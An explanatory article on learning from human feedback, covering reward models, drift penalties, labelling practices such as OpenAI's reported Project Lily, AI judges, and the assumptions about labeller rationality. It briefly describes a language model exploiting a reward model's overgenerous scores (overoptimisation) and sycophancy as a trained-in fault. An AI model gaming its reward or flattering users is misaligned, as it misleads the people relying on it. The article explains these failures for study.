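# Human Choices as a Training Signal for AI: How Labelled Examples Are Used and When They Fail

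## How are human choices turned into training for an AI system?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. It is the best known of several methods that use human choices as a training signal. Developers use these methods when they cannot write down what they want as a formula but can recognise it when they see it. For example, nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can read two answers and say which is more helpful. Training a large language model on tens of thousands of these judgements noticeably changes how it behaves.

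A large language model is a program, like the one behind ChatGPT, that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Most of its knowledge comes from a stage called pre-training, before anyone judges its answers. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates this stage with the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Over millions of sentences, training adjusts the model's internal numbers until likely continuations, such as "right" or "around", get high probabilities. The resulting model is good at continuing text but not yet at answering people, because a question on a web page can plausibly be followed by another question or an insult.

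Developers use human choices mostly in post-training, after a model's initial training. The choices come from labellers, meaning anyone who writes, rates or compares outputs so that developers can train a model on the result. Labellers produce labelled examples, which are cases with a human answer attached.

### Demonstrations and judgements

A labelled example can be a demonstration, in which the labeller gets a prompt (the user's question or instruction) and writes the reply that the model ought to give. The model then trains by next-word prediction, as in pre-training, but on a small hand-written collection of text instead of a large slice of the internet. Developers call this supervised fine-tuning. The model learns to copy the labellers by giving more probability to the words they would have written in reply to a similar prompt.

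The labeller can instead judge outputs that the model writes, perhaps with a score or a written critique. The most common form of judgement is the preference comparison, in which the labeller sees two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one.

A demonstration shows one good reply but not how bad the other possible replies are, so a model trained only to copy demonstrations has no direct evidence about which of its own habits to drop. A comparison provides that evidence, because the model wrote both candidates. Writing a good demonstration also takes someone who can do the task, while a comparison only takes someone who can tell better from worse. Many people who could not write a decent sonnet can pick the better of two. This is much of the appeal of training on judgements, since it means a model could end up better at a task than any of its labellers. However, the training depends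 on the labellers' ability to recognise quality, including in work they could not have done themselves.

### Turning comparisons into a score

Suppose a user asks why their bread dough did not rise. The developer samples several replies from a model already trained on demonstrations. The replies differ because the model generates words with some randomness. Reply A suggests that the yeast was dead and explains how to test it in warm water. Reply B lists nine possible causes. A labeller picks A. Other labellers choose between replies to thousands of other prompts.

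The training run that follows will need verdicts on far more replies than any workforce could read. So the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict what labellers would choose. It is usually a copy of a language model whose last layer the developer has replaced, so that it takes in a prompt and a reply and puts out a single number, r. The Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians have used since the 1950s to rank things from paired contests, connects these numbers to choices:

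P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose the reward model gives reply A a score of 1.2 and reply B a score of 0.2, a difference of 1. The exponential of −1 is about 0.37, and 1 divided by 1.37 is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a labeller will pick A 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 2.2 gives 90%, and a difference of 4.6 gives 99%.

Each prediction depends only on the difference between two replies' scores. Adding 100 to every score would leave the predictions unchanged, so a reward of 1.2 means nothing by itself. This is why developers often shift the scores afterwards so that some reference set of replies averages zero.

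Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until its predictions match the recorded choices. For each comparison, the training procedure computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's actual choice. In the bread example, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose A, as predicted, and 1.31 if the labeller chose B. The training step then adjusts the two scores, pushing them harder when the choice was less expected. The push has a strength of 0.27 towards a wider gap if the labeller chose A, and 0.73 towards a narrower gap if the labeller chose B.

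If a hundred labellers judge this same pair and 73 choose A while 27 choose B, the pushes in the two directions are 73 × 0.27 and 27 × 0.73. These are equal, so the gap stays at 1. The size of the gap therefore reflects how lopsided the vote was, which may differ from how much better A is. If A is only slightly better but the difference is easy to spot, nearly everyone picks A and the gap is large. The gap can also be near zero when A is far better, if few labellers notice the reasons. Treating the reward scores as amounts of quality requires a further assumption, that people make fewer errors the further apart the options are in quality.

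### Training against the score

Once the reward model is trained, the developer uses it to train the language model. The language model generates a reply to a prompt, and the reward model scores it. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This loop repeats many thousands of times without a labeller reading any of the replies.

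Left alone, the loop would go wrong fairly soon. The reward model has seen comparisons between replies of the kind that the starting model wrote, and its scores for very different text are guesses. A language model under pressure to raise its score will find the places where those guesses are too generous. (The name for the result, a rising score with falling quality, is overoptimisation.) The developer therefore subtracts a penalty for drifting from the starting point, so that the quantity to maximise is

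r − β × ln(p_new / p_start)

where p_new is the probability that the model in training gives to the reply, p_start is the probability that the starting model gave to it, and β sets how strict the penalty is. Averaged over the model's replies, the logarithm is a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions, the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

In this example, β is 0.1 and the bread reply scores 1.2. If training has made that reply 20 times as likely as at the start, the logarithm is 3, the penalty is 0.3, and 0.9 is left. If training has made it 22,000 times as likely, the penalty is 1.0 and only 0.2 is left, no more than reply B gets with no drift. Ratios can get that large because the ratios for single words multiply over the length of a reply. The penalty also keeps the model from giving only a few stock answers that happen to score well. It does not correct the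 reward model, so if labellers systematically preferred nine-item lists, the penalty would only slow the model's drift towards them.

Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in a 2023 paper of that name, trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen reply and lowers that of the rejected one, relative to the starting model. It keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces each reply's score with β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the model being trained to its probability under the starting model.

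### From video games to ChatGPT

The modern version of the method began outside language, when Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari video games and control simulated robots in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). A person watched two short clips of an agent's behaviour and chose the one that looked better. A reward model learned to predict these choices, and the agent trained on the predicted reward. Without access to the game's own score, the agents still learned to play many of the games well, and in a few cases did better than agents trained on the real score. People had to judge less than one per cent of what the agents did, which made the approach look practical for tasks that have no score.

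*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), by Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, applied the method to text, and OpenAI later did further work on summarising. InstructGPT then set the pattern for commercial systems. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors wrote demonstrations and then ranked sets of four to nine outputs for the same prompt. Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons because ordering four outputs gives six pairs and ordering nine gives 36. The rest of the pipeline was as described above: supervised fine-tuning, a reward model, and reinforcement learning with a drift penalty.

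Labellers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of GPT-3, the model it descended from, which had 175 billion. This result drew attention, but labellers' choices were used both to train the model and to evaluate it. The result therefore shows that training on people's choices produces outputs people prefer, not necessarily better ones. However, Ouyang and colleagues also reported gains on separate tests of truthfulness. OpenAI used nearly the same method for ChatGPT, released at the end of 2022.

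### What labellers do now: Project Lily

Companies say little about the daily work of labelling, and the most detailed recent account comes from a leak. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media, reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and assess the chatbot's replies. Cox had seen instruction guides, Slack channels, real prompts and the rating system.

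A contractor picks a task from a dashboard, reads the user's prompt, which can be a whole conversation, and writes a summary of what the user seems to want. The contractor then rates and critiques a set of replies that ChatGPT has generated. Sometimes a short profile of the user, drawn from their earlier use of the chatbot, appears above the prompt. IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, a second-hand account of the 404 Media investigation, gives the rating scale as one to seven. A developer can easily turn ratings like these into comparisons, since a reply rated six ranks above a reply to the same prompt rated four.

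The person who judges the replies in the middle stage may not be the person who asked the question. In the bread example they could have been the same person, but in Project Lily they are strangers. The contractor infers what the other person needed and rates how well a reply meets that need, so the label is one person's guess about what another person wanted.

Much of the guidance covers how replies should sound. Contractors mark replies down for too many emojis, "AI-speak", a patronising tone and sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear rather than what is accurate. They also check for replies that claim human experience. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, which also draws on 404 Media, ChatGPT may say "I found some information" but may not begin a sentence with "as a chef, I like to...".

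The same article reports that Project Lily does not grade factual accuracy, apart from flagging obvious mistakes. This seems to conflict with the instruction guide that Cox quotes, in which an excellent response must "provide helpful and accurate assistance". Both can be true if contractors reward replies that look accurate and nobody expects them to check. Tom's Hardware supposes that at least one other team evaluates accuracy separately, which is plausible but a guess. If no such team existed, a correct reply and a smoothly written wrong one could earn the same rating, and a reward model fitted to those ratings would have no basis for telling them apart. The claim about accuracy rests on one second-hand article, so it should carry limited weight.

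The evidence on pay and conditions comes from a single contractor, who told 404 Media that the work pays more than $50 an hour, is largely repetitive, and follows guidelines that change often and have at times contradicted each other. IBTimes Australia adds that a firm called Crossing Hurdles does some of the recruiting and that Mercor, an AI-training company, handles payment. The rate is well above what people commonly imagine labelling pays. The changing guidelines are a bigger problem technically. If the rules change in March, a rating of five means something different in April than it did in February, and a reward model trained on both ratings without their dates will learn some unintended average of the two sets of rules.

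OpenAI has confirmed only part of this. It told 404 Media that conversations pass through a version of its Privacy Filter, a model that removes personal details, before contractors see them, and acknowledged that the filter can miss things. When asked where it had told users that people might read their chats, OpenAI did not answer until after publication, when it pointed to a help page (Constantin, 2026, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*). OpenAI states in its help page on consumer data that authorised staff and outside service providers may access users' content to improve model performance, unless the user has opted out, and that it may send portions of content to providers for data annotation. The page does not mention Project Lily. The number of contractors, the seven-point scale, the pay, the changing rules and the treatment of accuracy come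 from the leaked material and from people who spoke to 404 Media.

Conversations on OpenAI's consumer plans are eligible for training unless the user opts out, according to IBTimes Australia, while OpenAI excludes business, education and healthcare workspaces unless the organisation chooses to share. The prompts that contractors see therefore come more from private individuals who haven't opted out than from people using ChatGPT at work under a company account. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review, for users who have turned on the relevant setting.

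### Automatic checks and AI judges

Human labels are no longer the only training signal, and for some skills they are probably not the main one. Developers can also use automatic checks, in which a program decides whether an output is right. The program can run a model's code against a set of tests, compare the answer to a mathematics problem with a known answer, or verify each step of a formal proof. The result goes into the same reinforcement learning loop that RLHF uses, with pass or fail in place of the reward model's score. The mathematics of the loop hardly changes, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) uses a single notation for both "preference rewards" and "verifier-based objectives".

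When an AI system's outputs are scored by tests or against recorded answers, people no longer judge each output, but they still choose the problems, write the tests, record the answers and decide that passing the tests is what matters. They make fewer judgements this way, and each one has more effect on the training. If a test suite misses a certain kind of bug, training on it rewards code with that bug just as it rewards good code.

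*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, describes AI agents that search for training methods to reduce ten known faults in a model, including deception and sycophancy. An agent reads the literature, proposes a method, trains the target model for about 30 minutes, checks the scores on public benchmarks and tries again. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Chen and colleagues chose these faults partly because a benchmark, "not a fallible human", determines whether a fix works. They acknowledge that the benchmarks are proxies, though. Fallible humans built those proxies, and had to decide which answers count as deceptive before any agent could learn to reduce them.

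The other substitute for a human label is AI feedback, in which a model does the rating or comparing that a labeller would have done. In an early demonstration, *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had a model choose between pairs of replies using a short written list of principles. They used its choices to train for harmlessness, but still used human comparisons to train for helpfulness. The practice has since spread well beyond training. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes language models labelling data and grading outputs in medicine, psychology and social science as well as computing. Models are faster and cheaper than human labellers, and they don't tire. Models also write training material. OpenAI reports growing use of synthetic data, such as prompts and multilingual examples that its own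 models generate.

People still write the principles or instructions that the AI judge applies, and they supply the labels that show whether the judge can be trusted. Calderon and colleagues propose a statistical procedure for deciding whether a model may replace human annotators on a given task, which requires only a modest set of human-labelled examples. Across ten datasets and six models, they found that a model can sometimes replace the annotators, depending on the model and how the researcher words the instructions. The judge itself has usually been post-trained on human choices, so it can pass on its labellers' taste, including their mistakes, to models that those labellers never saw.

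Much valuable work cannot be checked automatically. No test suite can establish that a long safety analysis is sound, or that an economic forecast is well reasoned from its data. For such work, a developer has to rely on a person's judgement, or on an AI judge that some person has found reason to trust, and the person may not be able to judge the work well. A reviewer with twenty minutes to compare two 60-page reports will still pick one, perhaps only because its headings are tidier. The reward model is trained on that choice exactly as it is on a choice between two replies about bread, because the Bradley-Terry formula does not account for how carefully a choice was made.

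Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to keep supervision reliable on tasks that people cannot judge well unaided. These methods are needed because RLHF trains a model towards whatever labellers choose, so the result matches what is correct or wanted only as far as labellers can recognise it. Such a method might give the labeller an AI assistant that points out errors, or break a large question into pieces small enough to check. Chen and colleagues list scalable oversight among the research problems that are hard to supervise, since it has no agreed benchmark for measuring progress.

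## What does learning from choices assume about the person who chooses?

A reward model learns about quality from labellers' choices, so its scores depend on an assumption about how those choices relate to quality. If labellers chose by tossing a coin, their choices would carry no information about quality. If they reliably picked the worse reply, a developer who knew this could reverse every label and lose no information. Developers usually assume the noisy-rational model (also called Boltzmann rationality, after a formula in physics), in which people tend to choose the better option but err more often when the options are close in quality.

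### The noisy-rational model

The model gives each option a value to the person choosing, and makes the probability of each choice proportional to an exponential:

P(choice) ∝ exp(β × value)

Dividing each option's exponential by the sum of the exponentials for all options gives the probability that the person chooses it. The number β (beta) sets how reliably the person picks the better option. The drift penalty in RLHF usually uses the same letter, but the two are unrelated.

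*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) describes β as a measure of how good an optimiser the person is, with random choice at zero and perfect choice at infinity. Suppose three replies about bread have values of 2, 1 and 0. If β is 0, the labeller picks each a third of the time. If β is 1, the labeller picks them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time, respectively. If β is 3, the labeller picks the best reply 95% of the time and the worst 0.2% of the time.

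With only two options, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(β × v_A) gives

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(v_A − v_B)))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with each reward score r equal to β times the value, so comparisons alone cannot separate value from β. A gap of 1 between two scores could come from careful labellers judging replies of similar value, or from careless labellers judging replies of very different value. This ambiguity does little harm if all the labels come from one source, because only the scale of the scores changes. It matters more when a developer combines sources, such as demonstrations and comparisons, because the source with the higher assumed β has more influence over the result.

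A reasonable argument supports the exponential. Suppose we know only that the average value of a person's choices falls short of the best by no more than some margin. Many patterns of choice fit this. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) selects the one with the highest entropy, which is the most spread-out and so adds no further assumptions about the person. The result is the noisy-rational formula, with a β that falls as the margin grows.

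That makes the formula a sensible default for someone who knows nothing else about the errors, but it isn't evidence that people choose this way. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points to an alternative that marketing researchers use widely, the random-utility model, in which a person's sense of each option's value varies randomly and they choose the option that seems best at the time. It also calls for richer models of how people decide with limited time and attention.

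### What the formula takes for granted

A developer who fits a reward model with this formula is treating several claims about labellers as true:

- Each labeller has a stable ranking. A reply is worth the same to them on Monday as on Friday, whatever they read just before it.
- Errors are independent. One labeller's slip doesn't make the next labeller's slip more likely, and slips don't follow any feature of the replies.
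- Errors get rarer as the gap in value grows.
- Labellers know what they are judging, so the value they respond to is the value the reply has.
- All labellers share one ranking.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls the standard approach to learning from human choices "doubly-misspecified", because a reward function represents one person's values poorly and a whole society's values worse. If 70 labellers like brief replies and 30 like thorough ones, they choose the brief reply 70% of the time, just as 100 labellers with a mild taste for brevity might. The reward model is fitted to the same 70% in both cases, so it in effect treats the choices of the 30 as mistakes.

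The claim about large gaps fails on hard material, where labellers can miss the reasons why one reply is far better.

The same survey of open problems gives an example in which labellers sometimes overlook the value of what they are judging. They always rate type A actions at 1. They rate type B actions at 10 in 40% of cases and, overlooking their value, at 0 in the other 60%. A wins 60% of the comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry formula puts A ahead by 0.4. But even if the overlooked cases were worthless, B would be worth 4 on average, compared with 1 for A. Comparisons record only which option won, not by how much, so training on them favours options that usually look better over options that are better on average.

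### Random error and systematic error

Some of these failures do much less damage than others. The most important difference is between random error, which does not depend on the content of the replies or on other labellers' mistakes, and systematic error, which labellers share and which depends on some feature of the reply.

Suppose that 80% of labellers would choose A over B, and that misclicks then flip 20% of the labels at random. A keeps 64% of the labels (80% of its 80%) and gains 4% (20% of B's 20%), so 68% of the labels favour A. The gap in reward shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75, but A still has the higher reward.

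If a share e of the labels flips, A's lead over an even split shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2e. Here it falls from 30 percentage points to 18. A cannot fall behind unless more than half the labels flip. With three or four times as many labels, the developer can be as sure that A is ahead as if no labels had flipped.

Now suppose that A is better than B by 0.5, with β equal to 1. On quality alone, A would get 62% of the choices. But B is longer, and its length adds 0.8 to its appeal without making it any better. The labellers respond to a net gap of 0.3 in B's favour, and the share choosing A is

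1 / (1 + exp(0.3)) = 43%

Collecting more labels now makes the majority less likely to pick the better reply. The majority picks it 36% of the time with five labels, about 5% of the time with 100, and about one time in a million with 1,000. A developer who checked whether the result held up in a larger sample would find that it did, so the check would not reveal the error.

Changing β doesn't help, because β multiplies the gap and cannot reverse its sign. A larger reward model doesn't help either, since it would just predict the 43% more accurately. The error also spreads beyond the pair that produced it. If labellers give extra credit for length across many prompts, the reward model learns a general rule that length earns 0.8, and training against its score then pushes the language model towards longer replies everywhere. (Length is a realistic choice of example, since labellers do tend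 to favour longer replies.)

### Why choices alone cannot separate values from mistakes

With enough comparisons between replies of different lengths, a developer could estimate the 0.8 quite precisely. But they could not learn from those comparisons whether labellers value thoroughness at 0.8, or value only correctness and are fooled by length to the extent of 0.8. Both explanations predict the same choice in every comparison. The developer would need to know which is true to correct the problem, because B is the better reply if labellers value thoroughness, and A is better if they don't.

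Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this. They were working on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches someone act and infers what the person is trying to achieve. They describe a person as a pair. The reward function R gives what the person wants, and the planner p covers everything that turns wants into actions, including all the person's biases and blind spots. Applying the planner to the reward function produces the person's behaviour, or policy, π:

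p(R) = π

The observer wants to recover the person's reward function, R, from their policy, π, which describes how they would act in every possible situation. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows π completely, so any remaining problem cannot come from a lack of data.

Their first result is that every goal is compatible with every pattern of behaviour. The proof pairs an arbitrary goal with a planner that ignores the goal and always outputs the observed behaviour, π, so the pair fits that behaviour perfectly. An AI system that acts on the goal it infers could therefore be badly wrong. Whatever it does, there is a compatible goal for which its shortfall from the best achievable result is at least half the largest possible shortfall.

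This may seem like a cheap trick. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, and scientists manage by preferring the simple ones, a habit known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that the habit fails here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. By this measure, three absurd explanations of a person are about as simple as an explanation can get:

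- The person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way.
- The person wants exactly what they do at every moment, and is perfectly rational.
- The person wants the opposite of whatever they do, and is perfectly bad at getting it.

In any pair that fits, applying the planner to the goal must produce π, so no such pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for π. Each of the absurd pairs adds only a few lines to that program, so it is close to the minimum length. One can also take any sensible pair, reverse its goal, and make its planner pursue the reverse of whatever goal it is given. The two reversals cancel out, so the behaviour is unchanged, and the program is barely longer. A preference for simplicity therefore cannot even establish whether a labeller wants accurate answers or wants to avoid them.

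Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, which would mean that Occam's razor actively favours the absurd ones. One of their reasons is that a sensible explanation has to specify the size of every bias, such as how an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They also note that people from different cultures disagree about what counts as rational, and that people sometimes disagree with their own earlier answers. These reasons make the conjecture plausible but don't prove it. Program length also depends on the programming language, so even the proved results apply only to languages that are "reasonable" in a sense they define. The result about reversed goals does not depend on the conjecture and is probably more damaging.

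### How far extra assumptions help

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of learning people's goals. People constantly infer each other's preferences and often agree about them. The paper attributes this to shared "normative assumptions", which are beliefs, not learned from observation alone, about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. An AI system would need some of these assumptions too.

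Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker game in which Alice holds a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win the money and think Bob probably has weaker cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think from his confident manner that his cards are better. These goals are opposites, but both lead her to call. An observer who understood each step of her reasoning might be able to tell which goal she has. Watching her play a hand in which she knows Bob's cards might also help, but the two researchers point out that drawing the obvious conclusion from that hand already assumes a good deal about how people work.

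Fairly weak assumptions rule out the absurd explanations of people's choices. If we assume that people get what they want more often than chance would allow, we can reject the explanation that they want the opposite of what they choose. If we assume that they sometimes make mistakes, we can also reject the explanation that everyone is perfectly rational. Neither assumption settles whether labellers prefer longer answers because they like thoroughness or because they are fooled by length, since both kinds of labeller are ordinary, mostly competent people.

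To tell whether a labeller's preference is a mistake, a developer has to decide which of the labeller's judgements should count for more. Suppose labellers prefer longer replies, but the preference disappears when they get twice as much time. Most people would conclude that the preference was a mistake. That conclusion assumes that slower judgements are closer to what labellers want, which no record of choices could establish. The assumption is still a good one, and much easier to defend than the assumption that labellers make only random errors.

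*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) had already shown how much a program can infer with assumptions like these. It kept the noisy-rational formula for each step a person takes, and added false beliefs and a kind of inconsistent planning called hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its value. If k is 1 and a step is a day, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 counts for only $55. But they prefer $110 in 31 days, which counts for $3.44, to $100 in 30 days, which counts for $3.23. On day 30, they change their mind and take the $100.

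Their program inferred preferences from three episodes in which a simulated person walked around a small map looking for lunch. The person ate at a donut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. The program gave a probability of 0.59 to a preference for the café, although counting choices alone would suggest a preference for donuts. It did so because the person took a longer route to the café that avoided passing a donut shop. That detour makes much more sense if the person prefers the café and knows they would give in to temptation on the way than if they prefer donuts. A program without hyperbolic discounting has to treat the detour as random noise.

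Evans and colleagues showed the same episodes to 50 people, and 54% thought the person preferred the café. The margin is seven percentage points either way, so this result is compatible with an even split. It suggests that people don't simply count choices, but it is weak evidence that they agree with the program.

A false belief could also explain the detour. In one version, the route led past a closed noodle shop, and the person might have been heading there without knowing it was shut. The program included this among the possible explanations, and some of the human judges came up with it unprompted.

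The program could do this because the researchers had given it a short list of possible biases. It would have wrongly treated a bias not on the list as noise or as a preference. The map was also tiny, with a handful of places to eat, so the program could check every combination of beliefs, tastes and biases, which nobody can do for a labeller comparing two essays. Evans and colleagues could check the program's answers only against other people's judgements, which they say later work should improve on.

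Researchers are still working out which assumptions are enough to recover a person's goal from their choices. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a person who starts out bad at a task and gets better, as a new labeller might. It assumes either that the person's average shortfall fades over time or that their behaviour settles into the noisy-rational pattern. Under each assumption, it proves either that certain methods recover the person's goal to a guaranteed standard or that no such guarantee is possible.

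One could also try to learn people's biases from data instead of listing them in advance. *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (2022) describes the results as mixed, which is roughly what one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

### When the model of the chooser is wrong

Any list of human biases will be incomplete, so a developer's model of labellers will always be somewhat wrong. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that even a small error in this model can, in the worst case, make the inferred goal arbitrarily wrong. Under certain assumptions, however, the error in the inferred goal is at most proportional to the error in the model.

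A tiny error in the assumed model of a person can be enough to make the inferred goal badly wrong. Hong and colleagues prove this for any assumed model and any set of observed actions drawn from a continuous range. There could be a person whose behaviour is as close to the model as you like and who would be most likely to take exactly those actions, yet whose inferred goal has a squared error of more than half the largest possible. But this person is very strange. They are strongly drawn to the exact actions in the dataset, and hardly at all to actions that are almost identical.

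The good answer covers better-behaved people. The condition is that if an action has become less likely as the person's goal shifts in some direction, it doesn't become more likely again as the goal shifts further the same way. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla doesn't switch to vanilla because chocolate has got better. A precise version of this condition, called strong log-concavity, gives the bound

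expected squared error in the goal ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between real and assumed behaviour

where c is a positive constant in the condition, and the divergence is the Kullback-Leibler measure that RLHF also uses for its drift penalty. If the developer halves the error in the model of the person, the bound on the error in the inferred goal halves too. Hong and colleagues also give a simple navigation problem that breaks the condition, so it isn't automatic.

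Hong and colleagues tested this in simulations and then with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players, then shifted the assumed model of the player step by step from a near-perfect pilot towards this imitation. The inferred position of the pad became more accurate as they did so. This is encouraging, but the unknown goal was a single number that the experimenters had set, and a labeller's idea of a good answer is much harder to infer.

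A proportionate error can also be large enough to matter. In the length example, the developer's model of the labellers and the inferred gap between A and B are both off by 0.8. Even without amplification, that error is enough to put the worse reply ahead.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows exactly which errors in the model of the person's choices leave the conclusions intact when data is unlimited. Which errors are harmless depends on what the developer needs from the inferred goal.

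If the developer only needs to know which behaviour is best, the noisy-rational model gives the right answer for anyone who takes every available action sometimes and the best action most often. The person's errors don't have to follow the exponential formula or shrink as the gap grows. In the earlier examples, the randomly flipped labels meet this condition because the better reply still gets 68%, but the labels swayed by length don't, because the better reply gets only 43%.

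If the developer needs to rank all possible behaviours correctly, not just identify the best one, the model must be right about everything except β. Even random flipping of labels fails this stricter test, because it shrinks large gaps proportionally more than small ones. When 20% of labels flip, a gap of 4.6, where 99% of labellers choose the better reply, falls to 1.35, while a gap of 1.39 falls only to 0.75. Suppose a chatbot must use one style for four prompts, and style X wins by 4.6 on one prompt and loses by 1.39 on each of the other three. X is ahead by about 0.4 in total before the flips and behind by about 0.9 after them. A chatbot that could pick the better reply to each prompt separately would not have this problem. The reassuring result about random error therefore holds for single comparisons, but not always for totals across them.

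Skalse and Abate also show that a model which assumes perfect choosers tolerates no error of any kind. All the standard models, including the noisy-rational one, fail if the observer is wrong about how heavily the person discounts the future or about what the person's actions lead to. This surprised them, since researchers usually pick the discount rate somewhat arbitrarily. However, their test requires exactly the right conclusions, and they expect a nearly correct discount rate to give nearly correct ones. Hong and colleagues' bound supports this expectation where it applies, because the bound grows in proportion to the error in the discount rate.

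### Known errors can be informative

Even a labeller who never made a mistake would choose A over B every time, whether A was slightly better or vastly better, so their choices would show which reply was better but not by how much. In the noisy-rational model, the size of that difference can be estimated from how often people choose the worse reply, since they make more mistakes when the two are close.

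Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, showed that irrational behaviour can reveal what a person wants, rather than only adding random noise. In one of their simulations, a driver has to merge into traffic, and an observer tries to work out how much the driver cares about speed. A driver who plans far enough ahead merges in much the same way however much they care about speed, so the observer learns almost nothing. A short-sighted driver who likes speed swerves off the road to overtake the car in front, while a short-sighted driver who cares less about speed merges normally.

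Chan and colleagues started with four possible sets of preferences, an uncertainty of 1.386 (the natural logarithm of 4). Watching the far-sighted driver reduced this to 1.383, while watching the most short-sighted driver reduced it to 0.690, about the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities.

This only works if the observer knows how the person errs. When Chan and colleagues simulated people with systematic biases and had the observer assume noisy rationality, the observer's conclusions could be worse than its initial guess. This result is more worrying for RLHF than Hong and colleagues' bound, because most reward models assume noisy rationality. An approximate correction often helped a lot, though. In many cases, the observer only needed to assume the right type of bias, even if it got the strength wrong.

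All of these people were simulated because, as Chan and colleagues explain, nobody can choose a real person's biases or look up their true goals to check the answer.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, apply a rough correction of this kind to language models. They give every comparison its own β. A language model reads the prompt, the two replies and the label, and estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias explains the labeller's choice. The comparison then gets

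β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half and k sets how sharply it falls. With k at 10 and θ at 0.5, for example, a choice with D at 0.1 gets a β of 0.98, and a choice with D at 0.9 gets 0.02. Three suspect labels then carry about a twentieth of the weight of one trusted label. The reward model can therefore side with a minority of labellers, which no single β for the whole dataset would allow.

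Horter and colleagues tested this on questions designed to trigger known biases. In one classic problem, people read about Linda, a former student activist, and most judge her more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. That is impossible, because anyone who is both is a bank teller. In the training data, the biased answer was labelled as preferred three times out of four. Horter and colleagues report that models trained with their method chose the unbiased answer more often than models trained without it, and did no worse on unrelated tasks.

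The labels were simulated and the questions came with known right answers or ratings of bias, so this is not yet evidence about ordinary labellers comparing ordinary replies. The language model that looked for bias got its verdicts backwards for some types of bias, so Horter and colleagues used about 20 annotated examples of each type to find out which verdicts to reverse. The preference labels could not have shown this, because most of them favoured the biased answer.

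## How consistent are labellers, with each other and with themselves?

A developer can test some of the assumptions behind a reward model by collecting more than one label for the same pair of replies. Labels from two people show how much labellers agree, and two labels from the same person show whether that person's ranking is stable. Developers often collect only one label per pair, which makes both tests impossible.

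### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two labellers give the same answer. It is easy to understand, but it overstates consistency because labellers can agree by chance. Two people tossing coins would agree on half of all comparisons. Chance agreement is even higher when one answer is much more common than the other. If two labellers each mark a random 90% of replies as safe, they still agree 82% of the time.

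Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. Suppose two labellers agree on 73% of pairs, and the pairs are balanced, so that each labeller picks the left-hand reply half the time. Chance agreement is then 50%, and kappa is 0.23 / 0.50 = 0.46. (This 73% is not a vote share. If 73% of all labellers choose reply A on some pair, two of them picked at random agree only 61% of the time.)

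How often are these two labellers right? Suppose every pair has one better reply, each labeller finds it with probability q, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.73

which gives q = 0.84. A kappa of 0.46 sounds poor, but under these assumptions it comes from labellers who are right about five times out of six.

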